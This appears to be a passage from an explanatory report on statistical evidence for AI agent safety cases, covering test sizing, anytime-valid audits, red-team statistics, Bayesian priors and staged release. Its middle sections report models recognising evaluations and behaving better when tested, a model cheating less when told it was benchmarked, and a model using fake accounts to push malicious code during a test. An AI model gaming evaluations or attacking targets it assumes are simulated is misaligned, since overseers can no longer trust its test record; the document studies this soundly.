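*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) goes further and relies on no past data. Electricity grid operators must check that the network would survive the loss of any single line. Fully simulating every possible loss takes too long, so a quick approximation picks out those that look safe to skip. Manoharan first tried setting the cut-off from past data, so that no more than 15% of the skipped cases would overload a line. When conditions changed, that share rose to between 50% and 86%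 on two of the three networks tested. Adjusting the cut-off as results came in still did not bring the share below about 50% on one of them.

Manoharan takes a fresh random sample in every control period, simulates those cases in full, and sets the cut-off from that sample alone. The bound holds however much conditions have changed, because each sample comes from current conditions. If the quick approximation becomes unreliable, more cases go to full simulation, which takes longer but doesn't reduce safety. The overload rate stayed within 15% on all three networks, and the method avoided 29% to 75% of the full simulations.

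The operator could audit its agent in the same way, but its limit is 15,000 times stricter. To show at 95% confidence that one month's 1,000,000 tasks included no more than ten serious failures, it would have to check about 240,000 tasks chosen at random and find no serious failures. Software could check that many, but then it might as well check every task. If a person has to do the checking, a monthly audit can rule out a large deterioration but not a small one.

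### Retraining as the cases change

Developers might instead let the system learn from new cases as they arrive. The debate-based safety case by Buhl and colleagues relies on this to stop the error rate drifting. The developers use debate to judge every answer and action of the research agent during use, and they regularly retrain it with the same rewards. The check is stricter for research papers that leave the datacentre. A version of the model trained for this check debates each paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

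The argument does not require the deployment distribution to stay fixed. When new cases appear, the agent may handle them badly for a while, but retraining on those cases corrects it. If no single decision can do much harm, the total cost of these bad periods is limited. Buhl and colleagues express the limit as a *regret bound*. Regret is the total amount by which the system does worse than a well-behaved one would have done, and with a perfect training objective it should be at most of the order of

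ρ × k × √T,

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions before the system is retrained, and T is the total number of decisions. Regret per decision is then of the order of ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system stays in use.

The bound shrinks too slowly to help the operator. Suppose that ρ is the loss of one customer's records and that the operator retrains its agent after every task. Ignoring the unknown constant in "of the order of", the bound after 1,000,000 tasks is 1,000 lost records, a hundred times what the operator tolerates. Bringing the average down to 1 in 100,000 tasks would take 10 billion tasks, or more than 800 years. Retraining only once a day, after about 33,000 tasks, makes the bound 33,000 times worse. The bound describes the worst case, and a real agent may well adapt much faster, but the operator would need experience to show that.

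The formula also may not apply to neural networks, because the usual proofs cover *convex* problems, in which training can't get stuck on a poor solution, and training a neural network is not convex. The developers also have to find out quickly which decisions were bad. If customers take three weeks to notice that part of their history has disappeared, the agent will handle about 700,000 more tasks before anyone can correct it, however often the operator retrains. And an agent that fails on 1 task in 100,000 provides only about ten failures a month to learn from.

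Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the model is retrained often enough to prevent large changes in behaviour, and that updates reach every copy. For high-stakes settings, they would need some other guarantee that the model will not behave differently in use, which they do not yet have.

Online training is best treated as a way for the operator to repair faults that customers and staff report. It can't replace a linking assumption, and like any other repair, it produces a different agent from the one the operator tested.

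## When testers, attackers or the system respond to the test

The calculations so far assume that the operator draws test tasks from a fixed distribution and follows its plan regardless of early results. In practice, engineers stop early or look harder at whatever seems weak, attackers change their approach when an attempt fails, and a capable model may detect that it is being tested.

### Stopping when the results look good

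Suppose the operator plans to run 299,600 tasks without a failure to support a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but the agent deletes a record during the test. The table of Clopper-Pearson bounds shows that one failure in 474,400 tasks would also be enough, so the operator keeps testing. After a second failure, the operator extends the test to 629,600 tasks, and after a third, to 775,400.

If fixed in advance, any one of these tests would have only a 5% chance of wrongly passing an agent that fails on exactly 1 task in 100,000. But the operator has given the agent four opportunities to pass, which raises that chance to about 11%. Each further extension raises it again. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that testers who check for statistical significance after every observation are certain to find it eventually, even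 if there is no real effect.

### A test that allows stopping at any time

The operator can avoid this problem by scoring the test as a bet. It chooses two failure rates in advance, an unacceptable one of 1 in 10,000 and an acceptable one of 1 in 100,000, and starts with a stake of 1. After each task, it multiplies the stake by the probability of the result at the acceptable rate, divided by its probability at the unacceptable rate. (This is the likelihood ratio from the release decision turned upside down, so a high figure now favours the agent.) A clean task multiplies the stake by 0.99999/0.9999, or about 1.00009, and a failure multiplies it by 0.1. After n clean tasks and k failures, the stake is about

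e^(0.00009n) × 0.1^k.

If the agent really fails on 1 task in 10,000, the bet is fair, because

0.9999 × (0.99999/0.9999) + 0.0001 × 0.1 = 1,

and the stake stays the same on average. If the agent is worse than that, the stake shrinks on average. The chance that the stake in a fair bet ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Otherwise a gambler could wait for it to reach 20, stop there, and make a profit on average. This result is called *Ville's inequality*, and it lets the operator look at the stake after every task and stop as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of passing an agent that fails on 1 task in 10,000 or more.

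An agent that never fails passes after about 33,300 tasks, compared with about 30,000 for a test of fixed size. Each failure adds about 25,600 tasks, since the operator has to win back the lost stake. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would pass after about 44,700 tasks on average. A fixed test that allows two failures would take 63,000 tasks, and the same agent would have a 97% chance of passing. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that a similar method, the sequential probability ratio test, reduces the testing needed by up to 40% on average when a model lacks the dangerous capability.

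The savings depend on choosing the acceptable rate well. An agent that fails on 1 task in 30,000 fails a third as often as the limit allows, but it would need about 226,000 tasks on average to pass. One that fails on 1 in 20,000 has only about an even chance of ever passing. Zhou and colleagues also use a version that estimates the acceptable rate during the test, which remains valid because each estimate uses only earlier results.

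The operator needs to support a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. With 1 in a million as the acceptable rate, it would have to run about 333,000 tasks if none failed, and 256,000 more for each failure.

### Choosing the next case

The operator can now stop testing at any time, but it still has to draw the tasks at random. If the engineers test more merges because one looked odd, the overall record no longer represents the tasks customers send.

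Zhou and colleagues instead test whether the system has a *failure mode*, which they define as a group of cases that makes up at least a minimum share of use and on which the system's average score falls below a threshold. In each round, the auditor names a group, draws a case from it at random, and bets that the group's average is below the threshold. If every group meets the threshold, no choice of groups gives the auditor an advantage, so the stake still has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

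Suppose the operator requires a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000 in every group of tasks, including same-name merges. An engineer suspects that the agent fails more often on those merges and bets that the rate is 1 in 100. Each clean merge reduces the engineer's stake by about 1%, but a deleted record multiplies it by 1,000. A single deletion in the first 390 merges would take the stake past 20 times its starting value. The engineer has to name the group and the rate before each draw, because a bet placed after the result provides no evidence.

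The experiments by Zhou and colleagues used much looser thresholds. In one, a language model extracted facts from clinical notes, such as whether a patient had stable housing. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the 83% threshold, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories of fact. An automated auditor that learned from each result soon concentrated on the weak categories. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately made a system worse at chemistry questions. An auditor who knew about the fault could demonstrate it with as few as 15 to 25 cases.

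Passing such an audit is weaker evidence than failing it. Zhou and colleagues run a second bet against the auditor's claim that their strategy will find a failure mode within a set budget of cases. They prove that no valid test can settle this bet early, because the auditor may still find one before the budget runs out. If the auditor is certain to find any failure mode eventually, a pass with a large enough budget shows that there is none; otherwise, it shows only that this auditor did not find one. In the chemistry experiment, auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance often passed systems that had the planted fault.

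### One campaign, one trial

Unlike ordinary customers, a fraudster is trying to make the agent fail and will keep changing the message until something works. When one fraudster finds a method, others copy it. An attack that nobody used in June may arrive a thousand times a day in July, so no single failure rate describes the risk. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur points out that an attack's success rate depends on the model, the attackers' procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, so changing any of the last four changes the figure even when the model stays the same.

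Suppose a red team sends the agent 500 messages over two weeks, trying to make it delete a stranger's records, and fails. For 500 clean trials, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.6%. But the team wrote each message in response to the agent's last reply, so the whole campaign counts as only one trial. Kaur considers counting each message as a trial the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the statistics in their own favour. One failed campaign gives an upper 95% bound of 95% on the chance that such a campaign succeeds. Five failed campaigns would lower the bound to 45% if each started afresh, with different people and no shared notes.

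These bounds ignore how good the team was. If q₁ is the chance that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe agent, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against a safe one, the likelihood ratio of a failed campaign is

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

The table shows how this works for four invented teams. A low ratio is strong evidence of safety.

| Success against an unsafe agent | Success against a safe agent | Ratio after one failed campaign | Ratio after five |
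|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.00002 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1% | 0.81 | 0.34 |

One failed campaign by the first team is stronger evidence that an agent is safe than five by the second. Both teams nearly always break an unsafe agent, but the second also breaks most safe ones, perhaps because it counts any deletion as a success, even one a customer was entitled to request. An attack success rate measured on only one model is not enough to distinguish the teams.

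The operator's release decision used a loss ratio of 100 and even odds, which gave a threshold of 0.01. Three failed campaigns by the first team would meet that threshold, and two would just miss it. According to Kaur, a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match one campaign of this quality, if unsafe models fail on 1 prompt in 1,000 and safe ones on 1 in 2,000.

### Measuring the testers

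To estimate q₁, the operator needs a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the fault. Kaur says that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers detect the fault, and that without this rate, readers can't judge how much evidence a clean result provides.

The operator's engineers could plant a weakness in a copy of the agent and include the copy among the agents the red team attacks, without saying which it is. Suppose nine out of ten campaigns against the copy succeed. The estimate of q₁ is then 90%, but with so few campaigns the true figure could be as low as about 61%, at 95% confidence. If q₁ is 61% and q₀ is still taken as 10%, each failed campaign against the real agent gives a ratio of 0.44 instead of 0.11. Meeting the threshold would then take six failed campaigns instead of three, in addition to the ten against the copy.

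The planted weakness also has to be about as hard to find as a real one. Engineers in a hurry may plant one that is too easy to find, which will make the red team look better than it is. Estimating q₀ is harder still, because it requires an agent that everyone already accepts as safe. When nobody can estimate q₀, Kaur advises using an upper limit for it, which understates the evidence.

### When the agent chooses what to attempt

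An agent can affect the result of a test without recognising that it is being tested. Suppose the operator's agent is allowed to pass difficult tasks to staff, and does so with 590 of the 600 merges in the test. The results still show 600 merges without a deleted record, but the agent carried out only ten of them. With no failures in ten merges, the upper bound on its failure rate for merges is 26%. If the agent passes fewer merges to staff in service, perhaps because a supplier's update has made it more confident, the operator has almost no evidence about what will happen.

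In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) recommend reporting such cases as not evaluated rather than as passes. They tested this on a simulated system with 24 components under three levels of demand. Of the 72 combinations, 17 produced too little data to judge, even though no fault was present, because the system seldom used those components. The operator should count the merges that the agent completed, and separately test how it performs when it can't hand merges over.

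### When the system recognises the test

One agent may be careful with every task, while another is careful only with those it classifies as tests. If the second agent correctly identifies every test task, both produce the same test record, and no rule based only on that record can distinguish them. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, whether the operator runs 30,000 tasks or 30 million.

If the agent recognises only some of the test tasks as tests, the evidence is weaker but still useful. Suppose it recognises 95% of them, regardless of difficulty, and never fails on those. Only about 1,500 of the operator's 30,000 tasks then test how it behaves in service. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, or up to 2,000 serious failures a month. The operator also cannot tell from the test record what share of the tasks the agent recognised.

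Running different kinds of test may not help. Kaur argues that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, every result depends on that strategy. All the tests together can then reveal no more about the model's safety than the strategy does. Positive controls are also less reliable when the target can recognize a test. A reference model that doesn't notice the test may be much easier to catch, in which case the measured q₁ is too high for the target.

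The newest models often consider whether they are being tested. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model did so in 96% of runs of one test, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether models act on their awareness of being tested. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, its published account of the model's safety tests, investigators used tools that read the model's internal state while it went through simulated situations. In 43% of the transcripts, they linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares this with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus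 5, and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because a safety case needs an estimate of how much more often the model would have misbehaved without that awareness. The 43% could reflect a large effect, a small one, or even an effect in the other direction.

OpenAI reports that models seem to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable, and that awareness of being tested has affected the results of some alignment tests.

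After Mythos 5 targeted a real software developer during an AISI test, AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test. More results of the same kind could not settle this, since both explanations predict good behaviour in tests.

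### Awareness need not change behaviour

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. They compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved well only when tested.

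Hsu and Arnesen then told the models that they were in an evaluation, which had no significant effect. Telling them the evaluation's purpose shifted performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use also guessed the purpose wrongly most often. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would have heeded in real use.

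An outside experiment found a large effect in one model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Adding the line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result may still be consistent with OpenAI's, because the added line revealed both that the task was part of a benchmark and what the benchmark measured.

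If the operator's agent were also about five times as likely to misbehave when it didn't suspect a test, the bound from the 30,000 tasks would rise to about 1 in 2,000. But neither study shows what the multiplier would be for a different agent and a much rarer failure. The six models behaved better in real use, which is encouraging, but that result is an average over ordinary decisions and doesn't rule out a rare, serious exception.

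A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens clean results more than it weakens failures. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the AISI incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. The operator should do the same if its agent deletes a record it believes is a dummy, because the agent might also mistake a real record for a dummy.

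### Evidence that still counts

The most direct remedy is to make tests resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes recent conversations with users, removes identifying details, and has a new model write the next response. These conversations contain far fewer signs of a test than prompts written for testing. For types of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after GPT-5.4's release, the simulation had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

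Predicting a direction is much easier than bounding a rare failure rate. OpenAI acknowledges that the simulation represents only risks above a certain frequency in current traffic, and that purpose-built tests can target much rarer ones. Agents that use tools are the hardest to simulate, because the files, services and databases around them also have to look real. The operator would have to give its agent a convincing copy of the customer database as it stood at the start of each task.

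A pilot with real customers avoids the need for a copy. Serious failures would be too rare to compare with those in the test, but minor errors, such as badly formatted addresses, might be common enough. If the agent made 300 minor errors in 30,000 test tasks and 450 in 30,000 similar pilot tasks, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If the figures matched, the operator would have its first evidence that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. The evidence would be indirect, because an agent could format addresses equally well in both settings but handle deletions differently. Staff would also have to approve deletions without revealing to the agent that it was in a pilot.

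Researchers can also study the model's internals. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found an internal pattern associated with being tested and suppressed it during simulated audits. According to a passage from the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, misaligned behaviour increased moderately, while suppressing other patterns, including random ones, had much smaller effects. This comparison makes it less likely that the increase came simply from interfering with the model. The experiment is good evidence that awareness of being tested had been improving that model's test results, and it gives some idea of how much.

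If a model still behaved well under the same treatment, it would be harder to attribute that to awareness of being tested. The researchers would still need a positive control, a model known to behave differently in tests, to show that suppressing the pattern reveals the difference. Otherwise they might have suppressed the wrong pattern, or only one of several. An operator that rents its model can't do any of this itself, so it would have to ask the supplier for results on the exact version it uses and on the control.

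## Counting evidence from outside the test

The operator's 30,000 clean tasks support a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, but the operator needs a rate of 1 in 100,000. It may have other reasons to trust the agent, such as a design review, limits on the agent's permissions or the record of an earlier version. Conservative Bayesian inference can add these reasons to the test result without overstating them.

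An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody who has reviewed an agent's design holds beliefs that detailed. An assessor who fills the gaps with a convenient curve adds assumptions, and these heavily affect the result when a test has produced no failures. In the conservative method, the assessor states only one or two beliefs they can defend, then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst result.

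### One belief and its worst case

The x + y − xy result was a worst case of this kind for the chance of failure on the next task. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to the probability that the failure rate is below a required bound, b. The assessor states only that, with probability t, the failure rate is at most e, where e is lower than b.

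Many priors fit that statement. A pessimist looks for the one that leaves the least confidence in b after n clean trials:

- The probability t has to go on rates of e or lower. The pessimist puts all of it on e itself, because a clean record is less likely at e than at any lower rate, so this belief gains as little as possible from the test.
- The remaining 1 − t goes just above b. Those rates break the bound, but they explain a clean record better than any higher rate would.

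By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the failure rate is within the bound is then

t(1 − e)^n / [t(1 − e)^n + (1 − t)(1 − b)^n].

Suppose an engineer is 90% sure, before testing, that the operator's agent fails on at most 1 task in a million. If the bound b is 1 in 100,000, the 30,000 clean tasks raise the engineer's confidence that the failure rate is at most b from 90% to about 92%. Reaching 95% takes about 83,000 clean tasks, compared with 299,600 if the engineer relies on the test alone.

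| Belief before testing that the rate is at most 1 in a million | Confidence in 1 in 100,000 after 30,000 clean tasks | Clean tasks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 83,000 |
| 80% | 84% | 173,000 |
| 50% | 57% | 327,000 |
| 10% | 13% | 571,000 |

An engineer who is only 50% sure needs more tasks than the ordinary calculation requires. But the comparison is rough, because the 299,600 tasks give a confidence bound, while the figures in the table give a probability that depends on the engineer's belief.

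The belief also has to be about a lower failure rate than the one claimed. If the engineer were 90% sure that the rate was at most 1 in 100,000, but had no further belief that it was lower, no number of clean tasks would raise confidence in that figure above 90%.

Zhao and colleagues compared their results with a RAND Corporation study of autonomous vehicles. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.1 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. The RAND method requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a vehicle is no worse. In Zhao and colleagues' results, an assessor who is already 90% sure that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than humans needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

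### What one failure does

After a failure, the pessimist has to move the engineer's 90% to the lowest failure rate the engineer considers possible, because an agent that safe would hardly ever fail. Suppose the engineer has ruled out only rates below 1 in a billion. A single deleted record in the 30,000 tasks would then cut confidence in the bound from 92% to less than 0.1%. Getting to 95% would take about 996,000 tasks with no second failure, about twice the 474,400 that the Clopper-Pearson bound requires without any prior.

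With vehicles, too, a strong prior saves a lot of testing as long as no fatal events occur. But after one death, Zhao and colleagues' assessor needs 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of about 4 fatal events per billion miles, whereas an assessor whose prior treats every rate as equally likely would need about 1.2 billion.

The worst prior also depends on the question. If the operator asks for the expected number of serious failures a month, the pessimist moves the engineer's 10% doubt from just above 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 28,000, which gives 2.3 failures a month. Someone who used this prior to calculate confidence in the bound would get 96% instead of 92% and wrongly conclude that the agent had passed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) makes the general point that a prior is conservative only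 for a particular combination of data, beliefs, statistical model and claim.

### When clean results start to count against the agent

These calculations treat the tasks as independent. The design effect corrects for a known amount of correlation, but an assessor may be unsure whether the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, include that doubt in the prior. Their model has two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability that one failure follows another. With perfect correlation, every result matches the first, so an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 99.999% chance of completing the test without a failure, however long the test is.

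Suppose the engineer gives a 1% probability to positively correlated results. The pessimist assigns that 1% to an agent just above the bound whose results all match the first. Confidence then reaches 95% after about 101,000 clean tasks instead of 83,000, peaks at about 98% near 440,000, and falls below 95% again after about 1.6 million. If the engineer gives correlation a 5% probability instead, confidence never exceeds 93%.

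Confidence falls because even an agent that fails on 1 task in a million should have failed at least once in several million tasks. A longer clean record is better explained by a test that could not reveal a failure, for instance because the accounts were read-only. If the agent might be incapable of failing, confidence levels off short of certainty instead of falling.

In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 1 in 21,000 at 99% confidence, if the tests are independent. Allowing a 0.35% probability that the tests are positively correlated raises that bound to 1 in 10. Their companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), finds that doubt about positive correlation makes little difference early in a test, and that doubt about negative correlation,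 where failures tend to alternate with successes, makes no visible difference.

A few isolated failures can help in the long run, because they show that not every result copies the first. They also make a high failure rate more likely, so the operator then needs many more clean tasks. A positive control is an easier way to show that the test can detect failures. If the engineer's doubt about correlation is as large as the total doubt about the agent (10% here), clean tests never raise confidence, and the operator should investigate the test before running more tasks.

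### Records that don't specify what failed

A log may record that a failure occurred but not what kind. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a vehicle's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. Salako and Muhammad ask how much more failure-free operation would restore 95% confidence after one failure.

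Knowing the type of a failure makes no difference until one occurs, but then it can greatly change how much more clean operation is needed to restore confidence. In a case with about 900 billion clean decisions before the failure, an assessor who knows its type needs about 10 trillion more, while one who doesn't know the type calculates a figure roughly a thousand times smaller. Both used the worst prior consistent with their beliefs. The assessor with less information reached the more optimistic answer because the simpler model cannot represent the possibility that a good monitor almost never fails in that way. If the assessor has set a minimum for the total failure rate but none for each type, no amount of clean operation restores confidence once the type is known.

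The remedy is to repeat the calculation for every way the recorded failures could divide into types, and use the lowest confidence that results. The operator can avoid the problem by recording whether each serious failure was a wrong deletion, a bad merge or a statement sent to the wrong customer.

### Releasing in stages

The operator can also collect evidence by releasing the agent to a few customers first. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) call this "confidence bootstrapping" in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Before each stage of the release, the assessor calculates the *confidence horizon*, which is how much more the agent can do before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit. Safe operation extends the horizon, which allows a larger next stage.

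The operator tolerates ten serious failures a month, so it can set a limit on the chance of exceeding ten. Suppose the engineer is again 90% sure of 1 in a million and the tests are independent. If the operator releases the agent to everyone after 30,000 clean tasks, the worst-case chance of more than ten serious failures in the first month is about 6%. If it instead begins with a limited stage of 180,000 tasks, the chance of more than ten in that stage is about 1%. If that stage is clean, the chance for the first full month is about 0.7%.

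The first stage would last almost eight weeks at a tenth of the normal workload, but less than six days at the full workload. Bishop and colleagues show that a growing fleet uses up its horizon in less calendar time, so the horizon should limit how fast the fleet grows. The operator also has to allow time after each stage for customers to notice missing records.

An agent with a true failure rate of 1 task in a million has about a 16% chance of failing at least once in the first stage. If it did, the operator would have to recalculate, and under the worst-case prior would probably have to go back to testing. The operator should decide on that rule beforehand, because pressure to continue will be strong once customers are using the agent.

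Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, would allow a release when the expected level of safety is acceptable but uncertain, as long as feedback quickly reduces the uncertainty. The operator's expected 2.3 failures a month would meet that condition. But the expectation rests on the engineer's belief, and the first customers bear most of the risk that the belief is wrong. Starting with customers who have little to lose would be kinder but would produce weaker evidence about everyone else.

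### From one version to the next

The supplier will eventually replace the model. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write that IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, which they consider too strict. A record from an earlier version is still relevant if there are good reasons to think the new one is no worse.

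Zhao and colleagues add a second probability to the prior: the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the assessor is certain of this, every clean trial of the old version counts in full. Suppose the operator's old agent completed 83,000 clean tasks, enough for 95% confidence. The new agent needs about 24,000 clean tasks of its own if the assessor is 99% sure that it is no worse, and about 219,000 if the assessor is 80% sure.

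That last figure is higher than the 83,000 the old agent needed, even though the operator now has more evidence. The engineer stated a direct belief about the old agent's failure rate but only compared the new agent with the old one, and the 20% doubt about that comparison is larger than the 10% doubt about the old agent. If the engineer has separate reasons to trust the new agent, the calculation should include them.

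Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, do this for a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 80% sure of a low failure rate in each season and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. They leave changes to the vehicle's software to future work, so the result does not cover a retrained model.

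Some grounds for believing that a new system is no worse than the old one are stronger than others. An added safety monitor is one of the best examples that Salako and colleagues discuss. If the new system is the old one plus software that can only block harmful actions, it fails only in cases where the old system would also have failed. Removing known defects is weaker evidence, since repairs sometimes introduce new faults, and better development methods are evidence only that new systems are usually better than old ones.

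A new AI model seldom fits the strongest pattern, because it is not simply the old one with a safeguard added. A falling failure rate across versions is not enough either, because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, some updates may still have made things worse, and the latest could be one of them. The operator can carry over much of its evidence when it adds a limit on deletions to an unchanged agent, but when the supplier replaces the model, the operator should carry over little unless it knows how often comparable replacements have increased serious failures.

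### Where a prior for an AI model could come from

The conclusions in these examples depend mostly on the engineer's 90%, and someone has to justify that figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with similar systems that had passed similar checks, and finding what fraction of them turned out to be as safe as intended. Salako and Muhammad (2026) add test results, the quality of development and formal methods for eliciting expert judgement. The American nuclear industry has used such methods where data were lacking.

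Earlier models are the obvious source of outside evidence about a frontier AI model. To support the engineer's 90% at 95% confidence, the operator would need 29 comparable agents, each shown to fail on no more than 1 task in a million. Showing this would take about 3 million tasks without a failure for each agent, or 87 million in all. Nobody can be very confident that a new model is comparable to older ones when it was trained differently and can do more.

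The training method might supply a prior if theory connected it to an error rate, which is the aim of the debate-based safety case. That argument still needs evidence that training reached the required equilibrium. Studies of a model's internals could lower the estimated probability of particular faults, such as different behaviour under test, but a researcher who finds no sign of a fault still has to know how often the method detects such faults when they exist. There is no established way to turn such a finding into 90% confidence that the error rate is no higher than 1 in a million.

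It is therefore right to object, for claims this strong, that no prior for a frontier model is yet well founded. Careful assessments can be badly wrong even in industries with long experience. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. Anyone who uses a prior anyway should show how the conclusion changes when t falls from 90% to 50%, and should not choose t to get the answer the case needs.

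The operator would do better to base its prior on the ordinary software around the agent. It could reasonably be very sure that a short program never lets the agent delete a record without a backup, and it could not be nearly as sure of anything about the model. Zhao and colleagues recommend the same approach for vehicles, where a simple safety system may be much easier to verify than the learned driving system. Software that can be free of faults also makes the mathematics easier. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a theory in which good development practice justifies a probability that a program has no faults at all. The program's overall chance of failure is then the chance that it is faulty times the chance that a faulty version fails. The paper proposed testing this theory by experiment.

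### Two lines of evidence

British nuclear regulators ask for safety arguments with two "legs", according to Bishop and colleagues' 2022 paper. One leg concerns the quality of development, and the other consists of independent checks, including statistical testing. A second leg is most valuable when it would probably have revealed a problem that the first missed.

The likelihood ratios of two results can be multiplied if the results are independent given the agent's true condition. The operator's 30,000 clean tasks gave a ratio of 0.067 between a dangerous agent and a safe one, and a failed campaign by the best of the invented red teams gave 0.11. Neither ratio meets the release threshold of 0.01 on its own, but the combined ratio of 0.0075 does, provided that both use the same definition of a dangerous agent.

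Now suppose there is a 5% chance that both the test and the red team used read-only accounts. A dangerous agent then has at least a 5% chance of passing both. The combined ratio is about 0.08, which is eight times the threshold, so the two results together are weaker evidence than the test alone had seemed to be. Checking the accounts would restore nearly all of the lost evidence, but running more tests on the same accounts would not.

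Shared assumptions are often less obvious than this. A benchmark and a study of the model's internals may both come from the supplier, and both may concern a version that the operator is not using. A monitor is not independent of the system it checks, either. Bishop and colleagues warn that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness without considering the particular vehicle it monitors, because its success depends on which hazards that vehicle creates. Before multiplying any figures, the operator should list the premises of each line of evidence and look for any that appear in more than one list. It should count a shared premise once, as a doubt about the whole argument, and check that premise next.

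## Judging the finished case

An operator that has spent months on a safety case wants it to pass, as does nearly everyone who helped write it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the 2006 Nimrod crash, found that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". According to Hawkins, Haddon-Cave concluded that proper care in preparing it would have saved the aircraft. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson blames such failures partly on *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and ignore evidence against it. Safety cases are prone to this bias because their writers know from the start which conclusion they are supposed to reach.

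The operator's head of risk may have to judge a safety case that someone else wrote. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) advise assessors not to rebuild the argument themselves. An assessor needs to understand why the system should be safe and to examine a few parts in depth. Starting with the easiest checks makes sense because any of them may show that the case isn't ready.

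### Does the claim match the decision?

The managers have to decide whether the agent may handle 1,000,000 tasks a month with the power to delete records. The assessor should write this decision down before opening the case, then compare it with the top claim, checking the type of failure, rate, monthly volume, permissions and model version.

If the claimed failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the evidence may be good enough for a release a tenth of the planned size. At that rate, an agent handling 100,000 tasks a month would cause ten serious failures, the most the operator tolerates.

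According to Barrett and colleagues, a developer writing a safety case can either make a strong claim, such as that a system poses no cyber risk, and accept lower confidence in it, or make a weaker, numerical claim with higher confidence. An assessor should check that the case doesn't pair the strong claim with the confidence that belongs to the weaker one. One sign of this is a word that changes meaning within the argument. Barrett and colleagues give the example of "uplift", the help a model gives an attacker, which may have a stricter meaning in the top claim than in the claims beneath it.

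### Checking the reported figures

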